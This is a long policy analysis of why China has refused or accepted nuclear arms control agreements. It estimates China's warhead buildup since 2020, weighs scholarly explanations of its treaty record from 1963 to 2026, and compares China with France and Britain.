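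The United States wants three-way limits partly to preserve its lead, but also because a treaty with Russia alone would leave China free to build. When only two countries had large arsenals, both could accept equal limits and feel safe. The United States now has about 3,700 warheads, while Russia and China together have about 5,020. If an agreement held the United States and Russia at their present levels, that gap would widen every year that China kept building. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to WDBO's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

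Adding the Russian and Chinese arsenals together overstates the danger, because it assumes that the two countries would fight together and that safety depends on matching their total. A country can deter two enemies if enough of its warheads would survive an attack by both. But American planners also want to be able to hit their enemies' missiles, so each new Chinese silo gives them another target to cover.

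Washington can also argue that it has already met China's condition once. The American stockpile has fallen by 84 percent since 1988, when China began asking for "drastic" reductions, but China first stayed out of the reductions and then built more weapons. An American official could reasonably conclude that further cuts would bring no Chinese restraint. The NPT also obliges its members to pursue disarmament talks, with no exception for those with smaller arsenals. Even Kimball, a persistent critic of Trump's approach, says China should do more.

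### The case for refusing

China's best argument is that nobody has proposed a limit it could sensibly accept. Any limit Washington might plausibly have wanted would have left the American arsenal several times larger than China's and required China to reveal a force that depends partly on secrecy. China's planners must also consider how many of its missiles would survive an American first strike and then get past American missile defenses. Kimball accepts that China is worried about a first strike and is expanding its forces to be sure it can retaliate.

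The size of the gap between China's arsenal and the other two still matters, although China's defenders sometimes exaggerate it. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) compares China's 620 warheads with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, but those larger totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia.

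China also had grounds to suspect that Washington was using it as an excuse. In 2020 and again in 2026, the Trump administration cited China's absence when it declined to prolong limits on Russia. If its main aim had been to restrain China, it could have kept the Russian limits and negotiated with Beijing separately. In February, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, recommended to the Senate a temporary arrangement with Russia. She warned that without one, the United States would have to deal with China's buildup while Russia rapidly loaded more warheads onto its missiles.

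These arguments justify refusing three-way limits in the form Washington presented. They are a much weaker defense of China's decision in 2024 to suspend talks that did not require limits. They also don't explain why China will not name a level at which it would join. If China is worried about an unfair ceiling, it could propose a fair one, but it has published no such proposal.

### Two countries, three or five

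Critics of the American approach say Washington chose the format least likely to succeed. Kimball wrote in February that there was no sign that Trump or his team had proposed risk reduction or arms control talks to China since returning to office. He urged them to make a serious offer of two-way talks, and the Arms Control Association noted that China had not ruled out two-way talks on reducing risk. Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions that would have the president pursue a new agreement with Russia and separate risk-reduction talks with China.

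The criticism is fair when applied to limits, since no American administration has publicly offered China a two-way deal with numerical limits. But it goes too far if it implies that China was only waiting for an invitation, because the Biden administration made a two-way offer on risk reduction in 2023 and China attended one meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that they had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal. What they offered, if anything, is not public.

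Russia objects to the three-way format for a different reason: it leaves out Britain and France. When the United States tried to bring in China in 2020, Russia answered that those two must join too. Both were American allies, and together they had about 515 warheads to China's 350, so a treaty that counted China's arsenal but not theirs would have been hard to justify by size. China has since passed their combined total by a small margin.

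Moscow still holds this view of the format. Grigory Berdennikov, who led Russia's delegation in the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, said in September 2026 that three nuclear powers were "absolutely insufficient" for discussing arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *В России назвали условие для обсуждения контроля над вооружениями* (2026). Russia's demand also protects China, because Beijing doesn't have to refuse a negotiation that Moscow won't start. A five-power negotiation would also be closer to the terms of China's 1982 offer.

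Kimball's own proposal is a five-power freeze on launchers rather than warheads. He counts fewer than 800 strategic launchers each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 100 for Britain and France together. The United States leads China by less than one and a half to one in launchers but by six to one in warheads, because American missiles and bombers can carry several warheads each. China would find such a freeze much easier to defend at home, and could still put more warheads on its existing launchers.

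In December Kimball added a second promise, that the five would not load additional warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. This would restrict China far more, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage and the promise, taken literally, would stop it from putting them on its missiles.

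## The nuclear buildup since 2020 and whether parity would change China's position

China more than doubled its nuclear arsenal while it was refusing three-way limits. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and about 620 now. Many American observers have hoped that a stronger China would embrace arms control as the Soviet Union once did, according to the editors' note to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how fast the arsenal is growing and why.

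### How outsiders count Chinese warheads

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) puts China's nuclear warhead stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and says production was slower than in previous years. The department relies on secret intelligence and seldom publishes its evidence.

Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists work mostly from commercial satellite images, military parades and official documents. They count the launchers of each type and decide how many warheads to assign to them. For example, China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a truck-mounted missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies their article, assumes that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role, which gives 100 warheads. If the real share were half, the total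 would rise by 50 warheads.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also estimates that China has 620 warheads (Choi 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). But this does not confirm the American group's estimate, because the same researchers produce both. SIPRI's tables summarize the researchers' more detailed work.

The independent estimate is not fully independent of the Pentagon's either. Kristensen and colleagues say the forces they can observe add up to more than 600 warheads only if they assign up to 160 to new missile silos. Without those warheads, their total would be about 460. So about a quarter of the best public estimate depends on an American intelligence claim that outsiders cannot check.

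The table compares the two series. The independent figure for 2019 comes from Zhang, the 2020 figure from the Atomic Archive, and the last two from *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and its 2026 edition.

| Year | Pentagon's annual report | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 290 |
| 2020 | Low 200s | 350 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | – |
| 2023 | Over 500 | – |
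| 2024 | Over 600 | – |
| 2025 | Low 600s, for the end of 2024 | 600 |
| 2026 | – | 620 |

The two series have converged since 2020, so some of the growth in the Pentagon's figures may come from better counting rather than new warheads.

American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but China did not come close. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within ten years, but by its own count it doubled in about two. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the Pentagon still tends to guess too low. It quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

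### Silos, submarines and bombers

In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The Yumen field has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. China is also building 30 silos for an older liquid-fueled missile, the DF-5. It previously had only 18 silos for such missiles.

Neighboring silos in the desert fields are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. If American planners assigned two warheads to each, they would need 640 to attack all 320 silos, or about two-fifths of the warheads New START allowed the United States to deploy. They would still need 640 if many of the silos were empty, as long as they could not tell which.

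The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in satellite images from several companies, though crews could have worked when no satellite was overhead. In the spring of 2024 China put covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to repair them. American intelligence had reported that corruption in the missile force had left some silos with lids that did not open properly.

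China's six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each, and Kristensen and colleagues count one warhead per missile. The newest missile, the JL-3, flies about 10,000 kilometers. It could reach the northwestern United States from the Bohai Sea in the north, but it could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, near the submarines' main base. The submarines are noisy, so they would be easier to find if they sailed into the open Pacific. The air force has perhaps 20 nuclear-armed bombers with regional range.

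China is working on what the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". Satellites would detect the heat of an enemy missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm the attack, and China's leaders could launch their own missiles before the enemy's arrived. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, as it would need to do in such a counterstrike.

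Launching on warning would make silo-based missiles much harder to destroy, but it would also leave a Chinese leader only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. China has not clearly adopted the policy. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping, who has removed several missile force commanders for corruption, would readily release stored warheads to the force in peacetime. They also note that the exercises could be practice for dispersing and launching quickly in a crisis, without relying on warning alone.

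### When China would reach 1,000

The independent estimate rose by 20 warheads in the past year. The fastest recent growth was about 100 a year, the increase between the Pentagon's 2023 and 2024 estimates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*. The table applies both rates to a stockpile of 620 in mid-2026.

| Growth rate | 1,000 warheads | 1,550 warheads | 3,700 warheads, the present American stockpile |
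|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 2045 | 2073 | About 2180 |
| 100 a year | 2030 | 2035 | 2057 |

China could own more than 1,550 and still comply with a limit like New START's, which covered only deployed warheads.

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, despite the slowdown it reports. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 84 a year, four times the independent estimate of the past year's increase. Kristensen and colleagues think China has made about 150 warheads for its 320 desert silos. Another 170 would be enough to put a single-warhead missile in every silo, but would bring China's total to only 770 to 790. The rest of the 1,000 would have to come from missiles with several warheads each, more submarines or more regional weapons.

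China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. To go beyond that it would need to produce more, and the two reactors that could supply the plutonium are behind schedule. Zhang considers this less of an obstacle than other analysts do. But even the Pentagon's highest past projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile. Zhang and Kristensen's group disagree about some details of the buildup, but neither expects it to bring parity.

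### Protecting the ability to retaliate

The most common explanation for the buildup is that China wants to be surer of striking back after an attack. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros described this strategy in 2010 in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*. A country following it needs enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, but does not need to match its enemy's total. *China's Misunderstood Nuclear Expansion* (2023), by Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, applied similar reasoning to the buildup and argued that American strategy was fueling it.

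Zhang also explains the timing of the buildup, arguing that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main enemy. It built its force of the 1980s to threaten Soviet cities and stopped building once it could do that. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but this mattered little because the two countries were then nearly allies. After 2011, China's leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy. American missile defenses and accurate weapons could threaten a small Chinese force, and the leadership settled the scale of a larger one during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

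If Zhang's dates are right, China's leaders had already approved a much larger arsenal when Trump proposed three-way limits in 2019. A freeze would then have blocked their plan, giving China a more specific reason to refuse than a general dislike of unequal treaties.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons were the main cause of the buildup. He notes that China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program in 1983 or after the United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002. American capabilities have since improved only gradually, while China began building three large silo fields almost at once. Silos are also a poor answer to missile defense, since decoys or maneuverable warheads would be cheaper. Russia, which has the same worry, put more effort into unusual new delivery systems.

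Zhao also reports that senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still describing the old deterrent as largely credible shortly before foreigners found the silos. Chinese state media then dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao argues that if American weapons had forced the buildup, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

Zhang's account answers the objection about 1983 and 2002, because the United States was not yet China's main enemy in either year. Silos make more sense as protection against a first strike than as a way through missile defenses, and Zhao accepts that they help protect against a first strike. The denials are weak evidence either way, since China is secretive about nearly all its nuclear forces. But this reply to Zhao also supports part of his case. If the same American weapons became intolerable only when relations changed,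 politics determined when China would respond to them.

### Taiwan, status and Xi's own power

The Pentagon suspects that China also wants to discourage the United States from joining a conventional war, most obviously one over Taiwan. It thinks the DF-26, a missile that can reach American bases on Guam, would suit the low-yield weapons that China is probably seeking. A Chinese leader could use such a weapon to answer a limited nuclear attack without destroying a city, or could threaten to use it first.

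The evidence for this explanation is less direct. Kristensen and colleagues assign only about 100 warheads to regional missiles and more than 400 to intercontinental ones. China could use the larger force to deter American intervention too, because an American president would have more to fear from any war that might escalate. But the force would look much the same if China wanted only to retaliate, so one cannot tell from the number of silos which purpose matters more.

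Chinese leaders have also long valued nuclear weapons for status. Zhao quotes Deng Xiaoping saying in 1988 that without them China could not have been called a major power. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao wanted a force that matched China's rank as a great power, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that status. Status is a weaker explanation for the buildup because Xi's predecessors held similar views but kept the arsenal small.

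Zhao thinks, more specifically, that Xi expects a larger arsenal to make the United States accept China's political system and live peacefully with it. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao wrote this year that the buildup came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. This would explain why China built so much so quickly, since an arsenal meant to impress an opponent has to be visibly large. His account fits less well with China's refusal to acknowledge the silos.

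Domestic politics helps explain the decision. As Xi gathered power, Zhao argues, he listened less to the civilian experts who had favored a small force and removed earlier limits on the military's nuclear plans. Few people outside the military could then question what it was building. Zhao relies partly on private conversations, which other researchers cannot check, but the faulty silo lids also suggest that oversight was poor.

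The retaliation explanation, with Zhang's timing, best accounts for the silos and the early warning system. Xi's control over nuclear policy probably explains some of the speed and secrecy. The Taiwan explanation would be more persuasive if China built many more low-yield regional weapons, which do little to protect its ability to strike back at the United States.

### What happened when Moscow caught up

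In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused. By the time talks on strategic arms opened in Helsinki in November 1969, it had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States and was building more. The two governments signed their first agreements in May 1972. One froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and the other strictly limited missile defenses.

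By 1969 Moscow had caught up with the United States in missiles, but the United States still had more than twice as many warheads in total. China has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, slightly more than the United States, though Kristensen and colleagues think only 300 or so have missiles assigned to them. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China could match the American or Russian number of intercontinental missiles by 2030. China is therefore close to parity in intercontinental missiles, the measure that mattered in 1969, but decades away from it in warheads.

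Moscow may have had other reasons to negotiate besides near-equality. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to improve relations with Washington. Both superpowers also worried about the cost of a race in missile defenses. The timing fits the claim that parity leads to negotiation, but one case with several plausible causes cannot establish it.

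### Why a stronger China might negotiate

A larger arsenal would give China something to trade. In 2019 it could offer only to give up weapons it had not yet built, and Washington could not know how many it would build. Now it could promise to leave 150 silos empty, a concession American planners could measure.

A limit would also be less likely to leave China unable to retaliate. If an American first strike destroyed 80 percent of China's warheads, 58 of 290 would have survived, but 200 of 1,000 would survive. With the larger arsenal, China would have less to lose from a freeze, even if the United States kept more than three times as many warheads. Revealing the arsenal's size would be less dangerous for the same reason.

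Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argues that China developed its approach to arms control as the weaker side, protecting its military modernization, putting new capabilities ahead of reassuring others, and keeping a great deal secret. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University, thinks this approach faces new difficulties as China's forces grow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* notes his suggestion that China might be about to enter a "new era" in arms control.

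In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu also draws lessons for Beijing from the American-Soviet talks, where regular dialogue and openness about new weapons helped each side avoid misjudging the other. His work shows that serious people in China are considering a change, but not that the government agrees with them. Zhao's account of sidelined experts is a reason for caution.

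China might ask for a bargain like the one in 1972, when the superpowers limited missile defenses and missile launchers together. Zhang expects the final size of the Chinese force to depend heavily on the missile defenses and accurate weapons that the United States builds. If so, China would want limits on those as well as on warheads. The United States, however, is planning a much larger missile shield.

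### Why it might not

China's own history is less encouraging. By Zhang's account, it decided in the 1980s that its force was sufficient against the Soviet Union, and it stopped building missiles and producing bomb material. But it did not turn this restraint into a treaty. It kept demanding superpower cuts, and in 1988 it made that demand vaguer. China may again decide that it has enough and stop building, but still refuse to promise not to resume.

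The Soviet precedent also involved only two large arsenals. Today no treaty could both give China parity with the United States and let the United States match Russia and China combined, unless Russia gave up all its weapons.

Conventional weapons make limits even harder. China worries that the United States could destroy some Chinese nuclear missiles with precise conventional missiles, which a treaty on nuclear warheads would not cover. China's DF-26 launchers can also fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. A limit on launchers would restrict weapons that China wants for a conventional war over Taiwan, while a limit on nuclear warheads would require inspectors to find out which missiles carried them.

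The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened American and Soviet leaders, and it persuaded them to reduce some risks without waiting for parity. In 1963, when the Soviet Union was still far behind, they set up a hotline and signed the test ban. The United States and China have never had a comparable nuclear crisis, and a Chinese leader who has not experienced one may see hotlines and launch notices as favors to Washington.

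According to Zhao, Chinese officials increasingly say that China and the United States must stabilize their political relationship before they discuss nuclear issues. For China's leaders, this means that the United States accepts the legitimacy of Communist Party rule and respects what they call China's core interests. More warheads would not settle a dispute over Taiwan, and they might make Beijing less willing to compromise if it concluded that its new strength was working. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of China's recent white paper (UTS 2025) similarly finds that Beijing is more interested in equalizing deterrence with the United States than in arms control.

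### What China could do to settle the question

| Act by China | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agreeing to give the United States regular notice of missile launches | China will reduce risks without waiting for parity |
| Continuing nuclear talks after an American arms sale to Taiwan | Political disputes no longer come first |
| Declaring how many warheads it has | A larger force has made secrecy less important |
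| Naming a ceiling it would accept | China wants a bargain, and the number shows how much it thinks it needs |
| Slowing its buildup in return for limits on American missile defenses | China was building mainly to protect its ability to retaliate |
| Adding many low-yield regional weapons despite such limits | China wants nuclear cover for a regional war |

Launch notices would be the easiest of these. Under an existing agreement, China and Russia tell each other about some missile tests and space launches, so China already has the people and procedures. The Pentagon says American officials have asked for a similar arrangement and that China has shown no interest. China's notice before the 2024 test flight was useful, but did not commit it to giving another.

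A Chinese offer of a specific number would be the best evidence of whether China wants parity. If China proposed to stop at 1,000 warheads while the United States kept 3,700, it would be seeking a secure force rather than parity, and negotiations could begin within a few years. If it insisted on equal totals, negotiations would have to wait until the United States made very large cuts or China built for several more decades. The trade that Trump described before the Shenzhen summit, a Chinese halt in exchange for 2,000 American warheads, would fall between these two positions, but China has not confirmed it.

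## Competing explanations of the record, with France as a comparison

Whether China ever names a ceiling it would accept depends on why it has agreed to some nuclear rules and refused others. Scholars have offered at least five explanations. The scholars mostly agree about the facts, so the best way to compare their explanations is to ask what each would have predicted at six moments when other powers wanted China to join an agreement.

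| Year | China's position | What the agreement required | China's answer | Its counterproposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | No nuclear tests, against 347 American and 221 Soviet by the end of the year | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Refused | A world summit on destroying all nuclear weapons |
| 1968 | A hydrogen bomb tested, but few warheads | Not spreading nuclear weapons, and pursuing disarmament talks | Refused | None on this treaty |
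| 1992 | Dozens of American warheads for each Chinese one | The same as in 1968 | Joined | None on this treaty, but it wanted "drastic" superpower cuts before reducing its own arsenal |
| 1996 | 45 tests, against 1,030 American | No nuclear explosions of any size | Signed, but has not ratified | No first use, peaceful explosions and stricter rules for starting inspections |
| 2020 | 350 warheads, against 3,750 American | Unspecified limits on all warheads, with inspections | Refused | The United States should first cut to China's level |
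| November 2026 | 620 warheads, against 3,700 American | Talks on nuclear risk and proliferation | Agreed | None published, though Trump says China asked him to cut 2,000 warheads |

China refused three times and accepted three times, in 1992, 1996 and 2026. Of the three agreements it accepted, only the 1996 test ban limited its own weapons. Gill and Medeiros call the ban the first time China agreed with other countries to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

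### Relative cost

One explanation is that China weighs how much a limit would constrain it against how much it would constrain its rivals, and refuses any limit that would bind it before it has the weapons it thinks it needs. Wu's account, in which arms control policy serves to protect military modernization, is a Chinese version of this explanation. China's answers in 1963, 1992, 2020 and 2026 are what we would expect if this explanation were right.

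Alastair Iain Johnston made a prediction that could test the idea. His article *Learning versus Adaptation*, published in January 1996 during the test ban talks, asked whether Chinese officials had come to believe in cooperative security or had only adjusted their tactics. According to Gallagher's summary, Johnston expected China to "free ride", or benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. China would cooperate enough to look good, but would not commit to a complete ban in 1996 if that stopped it from developing a more flexible nuclear force. China signed the test ban eight months after the article appeared.

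China's signature on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is hard to explain by relative cost, because China accepted a lasting gap in test data. Chinese weapons scientists and army experts cited by Gallagher said that, with so little data, designers would find it hard to trust even a small change to a warhead's core. China also had less money and weaker computers for checking its old warheads. The experts expected the ban to halt or slow work on lighter warheads that would let one long-range missile carry several.

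The Chinese government gave a more confident account in 1999, in response to an American congressional report accusing it of stealing warhead designs. It said China had mastered miniaturization on its own in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, China gave up less by accepting the ban than its experts claimed. Gill and Medeiros think the program may indeed have been further along than most Western analysts assumed. But the government was trying to show that it had no need to steal, and the experts had an interest in stressing how much China had given up.

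Relative cost can therefore still explain why China signed if China had what it needed by 1996, but that claim needs evidence other than the signature itself. Otherwise, no signature could ever count against the theory. Johnston's version of the theory did not allow this defense, and it failed when China signed.

China's restraint after 1996 also fits poorly with this view. Gallagher points out that China kept its moratorium even though its incentives to test soon grew, for example when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. However, if the American accusation about 2020 is right, China's restraint was less complete than it looked.

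The relative-cost explanation is weakest on 1968, when China refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it would have placed no limits on China's arsenal. One could count the political embarrassment of signing as a cost, but then the theory would fit almost anything China might do.

### Image and the fear of isolation

Gill and Medeiros attribute China's 1996 signature mainly to outside pressure on its image. Inside the government, weapons scientists and their military allies said China was "not technically ready" to sign. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would help preserve the peaceful conditions its economy needed. Sha Zukang, the ambassador to the talks, made this case to military leaders.

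China was under considerable pressure to stop testing. After France's last test in January 1996, it was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, formally protested, and President Jiang Zemin said publicly that he understood their environmental concerns. Some analysts thought China had called off a test in the autumn of 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid.

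If concern for its image explains China's record, China should accept an agreement when refusing would leave it nearly alone, especially among developing countries. That fits its decisions in 1992 and 1996. It also fits 2020, when other countries had no treaty to sign, so China risked little isolation by refusing. The Union of Concerned Scientists observes that China has always preferred multilateral treaties, which also make a holdout most visible.

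Scholars disagree about how this pressure works. In his later book *Social States*, Johnston argues that governments sometimes cooperate against their material interests because they care about the approval of other states. *Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy, instead describes "rhetorical entrapment", in which the United States appealed to commitments that China had already made in public. This could work even if China did not want anyone's approval, as long as it believed that breaking its word would do it too much harm.

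Entrapment fits the order of events. Gill and Medeiros suspect that China's leaders had decided in principle to sign by 1993, perhaps expecting to keep testing until the treaty took effect or under an exemption for peaceful explosions. China did not get the exemption, and it stopped testing without waiting for the treaty to take effect. By 1996 the promise required much more of China than it had seemed to in 1993, but breaking it would have been humiliating. This would explain why China accepted a sacrifice that Johnston expected it to refuse, but no published Chinese document confirms it.

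Concern for image explains China's refusal to sign the 1963 test ban less well than it explains any other episode. Most of the newly independent countries that China hoped to lead signed the treaty. China's leaders cared about prestige, but they expected a bomb to bring more of it than signing would. Condemnation also failed to stop China's last tests. China carried out six in the 25 months before its moratorium, about twice its average pace, and in late 1995 it opposed a United Nations resolution urging a halt.

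### American incentives and pressure

Medeiros argues in his thesis that American rewards and penalties did much to change China's policy on spreading nuclear and missile technology between 1980 and 2001. He adds that three conditions inside China helped or hindered American efforts: how far officials accepted the principle at stake, whether they had the staff and laws to carry it out, and how much the government's other foreign policy goals favored agreement. If he is right, China should change its policy when Washington offers or threatens something it values and these conditions are favorable.

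The best evidence for the influence of American policy concerns exports, such as the nuclear deals with Iran that China gave up. None of those cases is among the six agreements in the table, which American policy explains less well. Medeiros himself does not credit Washington with China's decision to join the NPT.

This explanation again fits 1996 worst. China made its largest concession that year, and according to *Coercive Engagement* the United States gave nothing in return and made no material threats. Japan did freeze aid, but Gill and Medeiros say many governments pressed China over testing, whereas the pressure over Iran came almost entirely from the United States.

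In 2020 the Trump administration pressed China hard on arms control and got nothing. Wu thinks that public shaming backfires because it confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon. The failure in 2020 does not refute Medeiros, since Washington offered China little in return. Medeiros had also warned that American missile defenses were pushing China away from arms control. He found that years of high-level American diplomacy had led Beijing to treat some of its own promises as political favors that depended on the state of relations. China behaved this way in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan.

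### Learning from experts

China had very few arms control specialists in the early 1980s. By the late 1990s it had a community of scientists, officers and diplomats who met foreign colleagues regularly. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry created a separate arms control department, which grew even as the rest of the government cut staff. If these specialists changed how China's leaders think about security, China should have become steadily more willing to accept limits, and should have remained willing through a bad year in relations with Washington.

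Johnston looked for this change and doubted that it had happened. He found that Chinese specialists had links to the same private groups that had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's thinking about security, but he still expected Beijing to follow its narrow interests. Although he was wrong about whether China would sign, he may have been right about how it reasoned. Gill and Medeiros found that the winning arguments in 1996 concerned China's national interest, not shared security. Gallagher also rejects the idea that China had learned to value arms control as Americans do.

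Experts had a more limited influence. Zou Yunhua, a military specialist, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development", which warned her colleagues early that it would become difficult for China to refuse. Specialists also enabled China to negotiate the details of inspections instead of denouncing the whole treaty.

The learning explanation fits 2020 worst, because China had far more expertise than in 1996 yet refused even to discuss limits. Wu, who wants China to learn, describes the process as unfinished. He says unofficial dialogues trained young scholars and gave missile force officers the confidence to take part in official talks, and he regrets that in 2019 the Pentagon stopped funding the dialogues that included officials. But expertise changes policy only if leaders listen to experts, and Zhao's account of Xi's nuclear decisions suggests they have been listening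 less.

### Arms control as a struggle

Many Chinese strategists see arms control as a contest in which the leading powers write rules to protect their lead. Wu traces this belief to the nuclear threats China faced from the United States during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, and from the Soviet Union in 1969. The test ban negotiations also led China to conclude that the superpowers would test as much as they needed and then restrict everyone else. Chinese officials still describe the history this way. UTS notes that the 2025 white paper says nuclear threats "compelled" China to develop its own weapons.

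A state that believes this should distrust any rule a stronger rival proposes, even one that would restrict it little. Such distrust explains China's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which relative burden cannot explain, and its lack of enthusiasm for hotlines and launch notices. Wu says Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their own forces can survive a first strike.

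The 1996 signature is also the hardest episode to reconcile with this explanation, because China accepted exactly the kind of rule it had been warning about. Gallagher's answer is that China cooperated when it thought the other powers were coming around to its ideas. The superpowers had declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and they later agreed to large cuts. Short-range nuclear weapons were also withdrawn from South Korea and from ships in the Pacific. By 1996, she says, China believed that the superpowers had essentially met the terms it set in 1982.

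Gallagher's argument helps explain why China was less suspicious in the 1990s and more suspicious after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But if Beijing thought the superpowers had met its terms, it kept only half of its 1982 offer, because it stopped testing but did not join in reducing arsenals.

Chinese strategists are right that leaders protect their advantage, but China has done the same toward countries with fewer weapons. It wanted to reserve peaceful explosions for the recognized nuclear powers and to make the test ban bind India. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, records that the five nuclear powers, including China, generally agreed that the treaty should not reduce their stockpiles.

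### Scoring the explanations

In the table below, "yes" means that someone who held the explanation would have expected China's answer.

| Explanation | 1963 | 1968 | 1992 | 1996 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Image and isolation | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| American incentives and pressure | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear |
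| Learning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Struggle | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

The image explanation is rated only "partly" for 2026 because China was not isolated before the Shenzhen summit. Status may still have played a role. The Arms Control Association quotes Xi describing China, Russia and the United States as the main victors of the Second World War, with a shared duty to protect the order that followed. A three-way dialogue on nuclear risk put China alongside the other two without requiring it to give up any warheads.

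The relative-cost and image explanations fit the record best when combined. China has accepted real restrictions only when it already had the weapons or data it considered essential and when refusing would have left it almost alone. In 1963 it had no bomb. In 1968 the treaty would have restricted it little, but France and India also stayed out. Both conditions held in 1996, and neither held in 2020. This rule is easy to fit to six episodes whose outcomes are already known, so it needs to be tested on another country.

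### France

France became a nuclear power only four years before China, but it was an American ally, a democracy and a member of the United Nations Security Council. If communism, diplomatic isolation or fear of an American attack explained China's behavior, France should have behaved differently.

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Refused | Refused |
| NPT | Joined in 1992 | Joined in 1992 |
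| Tests during the 1994–96 talks | Six, the last in January 1996 | Six, the last in July 1996 |
| 1996 test ban | Signed on the first day, then ratified | Signed on the first day, has not ratified |
| Total tests | 210 | 45 |
| Test site | Closed | Kept |
| Treaty limits on its arsenal | None | None |
| No-first-use pledge | No | Yes |
| Warheads, mid-1990s to 2026 | About 500, down to 290 | About 234, up to 620 |

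For three decades China and France treated nuclear arms control in much the same way. Time's 1963 article *The Nonsigners* describes France stubbornly preparing another test in the Sahara while other countries signed the test ban. France also stayed outside the NPT for more than twenty years, although the treaty recognized it as a nuclear power. Mao's politics therefore only partly explain China's refusal to join in 1968. A medium-sized nuclear power with its own ambitions could dislike a treaty by the superpowers even when the treaty favored it.

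France's last tests are the closest parallel. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson 2013) recounts how France observed a moratorium for nearly four years, then broke it to carry out a final series of tests during the negotiations. France went ahead despite worldwide protests because it wanted the data, and then signed the treaty. The combined rule would predict this, and it happened in a country with a very different government from China's.

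After 1996, France ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and closed its Pacific test site, while China did neither. France has also reduced its arsenal. The most likely reason for the difference is China's rivalry with the United States. France does not expect a war with the United States, as China might over Taiwan, and American missile defenses do not threaten France's ability to retaliate. France also had no reason to wait for the US Senate to approve the treaty before ratifying it. Apart from the rivalry, France had more test data to rely on.

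Refusing early limits, finishing a test series before accepting a ban and staying out of numerical treaties therefore seem typical of latecomers that want an independent nuclear force. China's no-first-use pledge, its growing arsenal and its habit of tying nuclear talks to Taiwan need explanations specific to China.

### Britain and India

Britain was also a latecomer, but it behaved differently from France and China. It has carried out only as many tests as China, yet it helped write the 1963 treaty. Gallagher notes that Britain also received American test data. Because it had access to the leader's knowledge, Britain had less to lose from a ban than its own test count would suggest.

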